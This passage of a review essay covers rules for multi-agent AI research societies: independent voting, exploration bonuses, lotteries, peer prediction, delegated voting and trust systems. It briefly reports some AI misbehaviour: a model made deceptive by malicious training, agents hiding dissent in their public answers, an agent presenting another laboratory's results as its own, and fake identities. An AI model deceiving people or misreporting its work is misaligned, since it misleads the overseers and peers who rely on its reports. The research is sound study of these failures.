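They have also not compared the society with other ways of organising the same agents and computing power, such as a central planner or a crowd without institutions, so nobody can tell how much the calls, judges and roles contributed. The proportions of mavericks, followers and sceptics are untested first guesses. The laboratories have also failed to stay independent once, when an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, took it for its own earlier work and cited the results. Two laboratories that appear to confirm each other may therefore be reporting the same experiment.

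### What separates accumulation from narrowing?

The evidence for accumulation and the evidence for narrowing conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Most studies that find accumulation compare agents that share their work with agents that don't. Tang and Yang, like Chen, Zhao and Cohan, compare AI ideas with human papers. A community like ASCollab could be more varied than isolated copies of its model and still less varied than human science. None of these experiments gave the same data to a community of agents and a comparable community of people.

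A shared record lets agents see what others have already tried. Whether they then spread out or converge depends on what earns credit. ASCollab's agents had a reason to try different ideas, because reviewers marked down unoriginal work. A leaderboard gives agents a reason to stay close to the leading approach, and a search engine that favours cited papers leads them to read the same ones. *Agora* (2026) tries to use both effects, with a shared record that recommends neglected lines of work alongside the leading ones.

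Following a leader works well when the goal is clear and someone can check the results, as in AgentRxiv and the experiment on faults in small models. It is riskier in open-ended research such as cancer biology, where there is no single score for detecting mistakes and a mistaken paper can pass review. Progress there depends more on agents replicating or challenging earlier findings, and on criticism both before and after experiments.

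Sharing also helps agents find new methods more than new questions. In most of these projects, people chose the goal, and the agents found better ways to reach it. Agents that all read the same archive can avoid repeating each other's answers, but if they run on similar models, they may still overlook the same questions.

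## Which rules favour specialisation over herding?

The people who run a system of agents can choose what the agents see, when they see it and what earns them credit. A rule that reduces herding usually has a drawback, because it withholds useful information or gives work to untested agents.

### Judging before seeing what others think

The simplest protection against herding is to collect every agent's answer before showing any of them. *POIROT* (2026) tested this on teams of agents that had to work out which member had caused a failure. The researchers planted a fault in one agent, and every agent then wrote an assessment of what had gone wrong. The agents voted without reading each other's assessments in one version, and after reading them all in the other.

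Agents voted unanimously more often when they read the assessments before voting, in all nine combinations of model and test. All the agents cast the same vote in 0% to 39% of cases when they voted independently, and in 30% to 79% when they had read the assessments. In a test with a team of trading agents, reading the assessments first also sharply reduced accuracy. Most agents had mentioned the team's fundamentals analyst as a possible problem, so others added that analyst to their votes alongside the real culprit. The analyst then had as much support as the culprit, and the committee blamed the analyst. Agents that had read the assessments tended to list everything unusual instead of naming the cause.

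Agents that answer independently cannot use each other's evidence. This drawback matters little for questions that agents can answer alone. On such questions, Choi and colleagues found that a vote on the first answers usually beat a vote after discussion. The drawback matters more when each agent holds part of the evidence.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) used tasks of this second kind. Each agent had documents that no other agent had found, and most could not reach the right answer alone. In every round of discussion, each agent wrote a public answer and a private best estimate that no other agent saw, and chose one of its documents to share. The paper found that discussion helped less when agents withheld dissent. A system that asks for both answers can at least detect hidden disagreement, and it could count the private answers in the final vote.

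#### Hiding counts and names

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), agents running on GPT-5, Grok-4 and models from the Claude and Gemini families answered graduate-level science questions and voted on each other's answers. The groups' choice matched the first vote 54% of the time when agents could not see earlier votes and 68% of the time when they could. Some agents cited the majority as a reason for their vote. The increase measures herding, not mistakes, because the first vote may have gone to a right answer.

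Showing who had written each answer made three of the agents vote for their own answers more often. GPT-5 did so 88% of the time, up from 81%. Showing authorship also made ties more common. At least two agents had voted for their own answers in 43 ties, compared with 22 when the answers were anonymous.

Anonymity prevents agents from giving extra weight to a known specialist. To get round this, agents can judge anonymous answers and a program can apply accuracy weights afterwards. Hiding counts also has a drawback when there is too much to read, since counts can help agents find good items. A compromise is to show the counts but list the items in random order, which reduced herding in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues but did not end it.

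#### Sharing results at intervals

In the research society that Asaria and colleagues run, laboratories share results only at periodic conferences. The best interval between conferences is an open question, because longer intervals also delay the spread of good results.

Suppose 50 laboratories each run one experiment a day, and 20% succeed. One laboratory finds a method that would raise this to 30%. With a conference every 30 days, the other 49 wait 15 days on average to hear about it and miss about 74 successes (49 × 15 × 0.1). A conference every ten days would reduce the loss to about 25. The longer delay is worthwhile only if the laboratories use it to find an even better method, or to discover that the new one is worse than it seemed. As with sparse communication between researchers, this is most likely when the problem is hard and early evidence is unreliable.

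Laboratories could probably share failed results immediately, since the main use of these results is to save others from repeating the same experiments. But one mistaken report of failure could turn every laboratory away from a good method.

Whoever controls the timing can also influence the outcome. When Arghal and colleagues had language models control how accurate other agents' information was, a planner that considered the effect on later agents shifted the agents' opinions far more than one that considered only the next agent. Fixing the schedule before any results come in leaves less room for this influence.

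### Giving newcomers a chance

Independent judgement doesn't help an agent that nobody hires. A client that always picks the top scorer may never learn that a newcomer is better, so the system needs to give clients some reason to try agents with short records.

#### Exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus adds to the score of agents with few completed jobs. In 2002 Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer analysed a rule under which a client always hires the agent with the highest value of:

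measured success rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of jobs that all the agents have done, and n is the number that this agent has done. Suppose an incumbent has succeeded at 60 of its 100 jobs and a newcomer has failed its only one, so t is 101:

- **Incumbent:** 0.60 + √(2 × 4.615 / 100) = 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90
- **Newcomer:** 0 + √(2 × 4.615 / 1) = 3.04

The client therefore tries the newcomer again. If the newcomer fails every time, the client returns to the incumbent after the 12th failure, having lost about seven successes. A newcomer that normally succeeds at 90% of its jobs would recover from its bad start.

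Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of jobs going to worse agents grows only with the logarithm of the total number of jobs. The proof assumes that each agent's success rate stays the same, which is not true of agents that improve with practice. To encourage specialisation, a client would also have to calculate the rate and the bonus separately for each skill, so that an experienced coder counts as a newcomer to proofs. This multiplies the number of trials needed.

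These trials are practical if the jobs use few resources and their results are easy to check. They are also open to abuse, because the rule gives every untried agent one job before it compares any scores. An operator that registers 1,000 new identities can therefore claim at least 1,000 jobs.

#### Lotteries

Asaria and colleagues plan to use a lottery whenever their judges can see the applicants' reputations. The lottery selects among proposals close to the funding line, where a well-known name could otherwise determine which one is funded.

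For example, a call might attract 100 proposals for 20 grants. The ten best proposals receive grants outright, and the next 20 enter a draw for the remaining ten. A proposal ranked 25th then has a 50% chance of a grant, whereas it would have none if all 20 grants were awarded by rank. The average rank of the ten winners in the draw worsens from 15.5 to 20.5. That is a small loss if the judges cannot reliably tell the 15th proposal from the 25th, and a larger one if they can. A newcomer whom the judges rank 40th still has no chance of a grant.

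A lottery also rewards applicants for submitting many proposals. One small call for proposals in the society drew close to a hundred, because writing one takes an agent very little effort. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee, a limit on proposals from each laboratory or a quick first screening, but have not settled on one.

#### Scores that fade

Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor lets a ranking follow agents as they improve or decline, but a score based mainly on recent results is less reliable. The table compares two forgetting factors. The third column gives the standard deviation of the score for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, and the last column is an estimate.

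| Weight that old results keep after each job | Most evidence a score can hold | Typical swing in the score | Chance that a 60% agent outranks a 70% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 jobs | 9 points | 26% |
| 0.99 | 100 jobs | 3 points | 2% |

Letting old results fade does little by itself to help an unlucky newcomer. If the newcomer fails its first job, its score drops to 0.33. As that failure fades, the score climbs back towards its starting value of 0.5 but never passes it, so an incumbent with a steady 0.6 stays ahead. An agent that cheated can benefit more from fading, because it only has to wait.

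The same method can help recent papers compete with old ones. If citations lose 10% of their weight each month, 100 citations from a year ago count as 28. But age is a poor guide to whether a paper is still right. Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, a design for a publishing system for research agents, instead marks a paper as stale when something happens to the work it cites:

staleness = 1 − (1 − δ₁) × (1 − δ₂) × …

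Each cited paper has a δ, which is 1 if the paper has been retracted, 0.6 after a major revision, 0.2 after a minor correction and −0.1 after a successful replication. The system flags any paper whose staleness exceeds 0.3. Minor corrections to two cited papers are enough for a flag, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, but one minor correction and one replication give only 1 − 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.12. A single retraction always gives 1, even if the citing paper mentioned the retracted work only in passing. Dogah describes the weights as initial defaults that still need testing.

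### Votes that draw out private knowledge

Even when agents answer independently and newcomers take part, most agents can make the same mistake while a few recognise it. To try to identify those few, some voting methods collect more than an answer from each agent.

#### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published one such method in 2017. According to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

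In one test, the researchers asked MIT students whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but only about a third answered "no", according to figures from McCoy that RetailWire reported. The students had predicted that 23% would. Because "no" was about ten points more popular than they had predicted, the method picks "no". It works here because those who knew the capital also knew that most people would get it wrong, while those who were wrong expected nearly everyone to agree with them.

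The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It depends on people having some idea of what others think. If they all predicted an even split between two answers, it would return the majority's choice.

With language models, the surprisingly popular method has so far done worse than a majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* compared the two using four strong models on a general knowledge test, and the surprisingly popular answer was right 88.3% of the time, against 89.3% for the majority answer. The paper calculated the predictions from how often the models' answers coincided across all the questions, rather than asking the models to predict each other's answers.

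In one example from the paper, two models are always right and two choose between the options at random. When both random choices are wrong, the vote is tied two to two. Because the two good models always agree, the statistics predict strong support for their answer. Two votes fall short of that prediction, so the wrong answer becomes the surprisingly popular one and the method picks it. The method is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote with random tie-breaks.

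A reversed version, which bases each prediction on the answers that the models did not give, reached 90.0% on the same test, still below the best single model's 91.0%. On the hard questions, where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, it was right only 18.7% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the majority.

Shared training makes such questions common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, a minority usually had the correct answer. For that answer to be surprisingly popular, the models would have to predict the common mistake, and a model that predicts others will answer as it does would not. Asking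 the models to predict each other's answers on these questions would test the method more directly.

#### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an agent for an answer that helps to predict what other agents will answer. The reasoning is that a true and informative answer is evidence about the world, and therefore about what others who know something about it will report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one agent's answer before and after seeing another's. The second agent then earns:

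log(probability after) − log(probability before)

The agent can be scored without anyone knowing the right answer. It earns log 2, or 0.69, if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, and loses the same amount if its answer lowers the estimate from 25% to 12.5%.

Qiu and colleagues used this reward to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made deceptive. The reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Having a model judge the answers directly was less robust. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

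A theorem shows that, under this method, no agent can expect to gain by being the only one to lie if all the agents and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues proved an approximate version for agents with different beliefs, provided the group is large and diverse. Neither version covers an operator that changes the answers of many agents at once.

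The theorem also concerns honesty, and an honest agent can be wrong. If copies of one model share a false belief, an agent can earn a reward for reporting it, because the report helps to predict the others' answers. A correct answer may earn less, unless the expert knows that most agents make this mistake. Agents must answer in private, because an agent that saw a peer's answer could copy it and predict that peer perfectly. The method also requires many rounds in large groups, since comparing every pair among 100 agents takes 10,000 rounds for each expert.

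### Passing votes to experts

Delegated voting, also known as liquid democracy, uses specialisation directly. An agent can cast its own vote or pass it to another agent, which can pass it on again. The agent that finally votes does so with the weight of every vote it has received.

Suppose 101 agents decide between two options. Sixty know nothing about the subject and are right half the time, and the other 41 are specialists who are right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent.

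| What the 60 non-specialists do | Group is right |
|---|---|
| Vote for themselves | 95% |
| Delegate evenly, so that each specialist has two or three votes | More than 99% |
| All delegate to the same specialist | 70% |

Delegation helps when it removes random votes but still leaves many independent ones. If every vote goes to one agent, the group's decisions are only as good as that agent's. Votes became concentrated in the German Pirate Party, where members delegated so many to one linguistics professor that, according to Der Spiegel, his vote was "like a decree".

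#### Why local rules can fail

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) proved in *Liquid Democracy* that no local rule for delegating votes can meet two modest requirements at once, even if agents delegate only to others who are more often right. The rule must do clearly better than direct voting in some large groups, and any harm it does must shrink to nothing as groups grow. A rule is local if each agent decides by looking only at the agents it knows and which of them are more often right than itself.

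A simple example is a star network, in which everyone knows only the agent at the centre. The centre is right 80% of the time, and each of the others is right two thirds of the time. If everyone delegates to the centre, the group is right 80% of the time whatever its size. With direct voting, a group of 11 is right 90% of the time, approaching 100% as the group grows.

A rule that never delegates when an agent knows only one better agent avoids this trap, but it can still fail. Any local rule that ever helps must delegate in some situation, for example when an agent knows three better ones. The proof constructs a large group in which many agents are in that situation and all know the same three. If each of the three is right 70% of the time, all three are wrong together 2.7% of the time, and they hold enough votes to swing the result. No agent can detect this, because each sees only its own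 delegation.

#### Caps and other remedies

Kahng and colleagues proved that a central program meets both requirements if it caps the votes that any agent can hold, provided that no agent is almost always right or almost always wrong. In the proof, the cap must grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the group's size. For 10,000 agents, that square root is about 3. The proof applies to very large groups and does not give the best cap for a particular group, but it suggests keeping the cap low. In a star of 101 agents, even a cap of ten votes would make the group right more than 99% of the time. However, a low cap also prevents an outstanding expert from having much more influence than an average one.

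Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018) proposed a gentler remedy in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*. Each voter names several acceptable delegates, and a program chooses among them to keep the largest number of votes held by any one delegate small. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) lets voters add a ballot of their own, which counts if their delegates abstain or delegate in a circle.

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) replies that caps may be unnecessary. It proves that power stays limited if every voter could delegate to many others and some always vote directly. This holds, for instance, if each voter has a fixed chance of delegating and picks at random among all the more competent voters. AI agents that consult the same leaderboard would not meet that condition, because they would all pick the agent at the top.

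#### Experts who fail together

These results assume that voters make independent errors. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) proved that delegating to whoever is better on average can do harm when voters all see the same public report after delegating, since that report may be misleading.

Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading, and ordinary agents are right 70% of the time in both cases. Specialists are right 99% of the time when it is accurate and 45% of the time when it is misleading. They average 72%, so delegating to them looks worthwhile. But in a large group, direct voting is almost always right, while a vote among the specialists alone is almost always wrong when the report is misleading. Delegation therefore reduces the group's accuracy to about 50%. AI specialists that run on one model and read the same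 faulty page could fail this way. A safer rule, which Gilbert and colleagues also analysed, is to delegate only to agents that are more accurate in both cases, though few may qualify.

Few tests have used language models so far. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 answers from one small model into 16 groups and treated each group as a voter. A group kept more of its vote when its own answers agreed, and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. This method was right on 42.2% of about 12,000 hard questions, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote. The whole gain came from deciding when to delegate. Trying to favour better delegates never helped, and made results worse in 11 of 25 versions. All the voters ran on the same model, so there were no real specialists to favour.

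Agents may also delegate too often. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and did worse than they would have with a majority vote. It warns that one capable AI agent could collect delegations from many users.

### Fake and coordinated support

Caps and counts rely on agents being independent, but one operator can run thousands of copies of one agent. Under the basic reputation formula, 100 invented successes give an agent a score of 101/102, or 0.99. A system can respond by checking where the praise comes from.

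#### Trust that starts from known members

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust in 2003 for networks in which strangers shared files. Each member divides its trust among those that have served it well, and praise counts for more if it comes from a member that others trust. A fixed share of all trust, a, always goes back to a few founding members whom the operators know:

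trust in an agent = (1 − a) × (trust passed on by all members) + a × (its share as a founding member)

A program repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. Copies that praise only each other get no trust unless some comes from outside their circle. If outsiders mistakenly give the circle 1% of their trust, it ends up with 3.8% of the total when a = 0.2, whether it contains ten copies or ten thousand. With a = 0.5, it gets only 1%, but the founding members always hold at least half of all the trust.

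In the original simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files, even when malicious members worked together. Its weakness is that a member's rank depends on how close it is to the founders. An honest newcomer has no trust until an established member tries it, so early leads can become permanent.

#### Discounting an agent's own citations

Traxia's index for agents is based on the h-index for human researchers. It is the largest number h for which an agent has h papers with at least h citations each. Dogah gives a citation only a tenth of the normal weight if it comes from the same agent or from another agent with the same human sponsor.

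Suppose an agent has ten papers, each cited ten times by other agents of its sponsor. Its index would normally be 10. With the discount, each paper has a weighted count of 1, so the index is also 1. The discount still lets an agent build on its own earlier work, but it doesn't limit the total credit from these citations. A hundred of them for each paper would bring the index back to 10, and agents can write the citing papers with little effort. Counting each sponsor only once per paper would prevent this. Neither rule helps if several sponsors cooperate or one sponsor uses several names.

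Dogah also proposes that agents stake part of their reputation on papers they vouch for. They would lose that stake if the paper were retracted and gain reputation if others replicated the work. This would reward agents for recognising good work before it becomes popular, which is the opposite of herding. Newcomers, however, have little to stake. Access to some of the system's features also depends on the index, so an early lead could help an agent get further ahead. Traxia is only partly built, and Dogah reports no experiments with it.

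### Matching rules to failures

Some of these rules conflict. A bonus for newcomers rewards operators for creating fake identities, while a system that trusts only established members keeps honest newcomers out. A system can combine the two rules by giving the bonus to each operator instead of each agent, so that registering more copies brings no extra trials. That requires a reliable record of who runs which agent.

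| Failure | Rule | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early votes sway later ones | Collect all answers before showing any | First answers cannot use others' evidence | Tested on AI agents |
| Popular items take most of the attention | Hide counts or list items in random order | Good items take longer to find | Tested on AI agents |
| Everyone adopts one approach too soon | Share results at intervals | Good news travels slowly | In use among AI agents, without a comparison |
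| Good newcomers get no work | Exploration bonus | Weak newcomers get jobs too | Mathematical proof |
| Well-known names win close decisions | Lottery near the funding line | Some weaker proposals win | Proposed for AI agents |
| Old records hide current quality | Fading scores | Rankings become less reliable | In use among AI agents |
| One overall score sends all work to one agent | Separate scores for each skill | Scores need many more jobs | Simulated market of AI agents, inconclusive |
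| Unreliable agents become prominent | Weaken the links that favour them | Someone must know who is reliable | Tested on AI agents |
| Most voters share a mistake | Surprisingly popular answer | Voters must predict each other | Helped people, but did worse than a majority vote with AI models |
| Agents gain by giving false answers | Peer prediction | Many comparisons, and shared mistakes can pay | Tested on AI models |
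| Non-specialists outvote specialists | Delegated voting with a cap | The best specialist has limited influence | Proof for caps; delegation without one tested on copies of one AI model |
| Copies praise each other | Trust that starts from known members | Founders keep power and newcomers start with none | Simulated file-sharing networks |
| Agents cite their own group's work | Discount on such citations | Large numbers can still overcome it | Design only |
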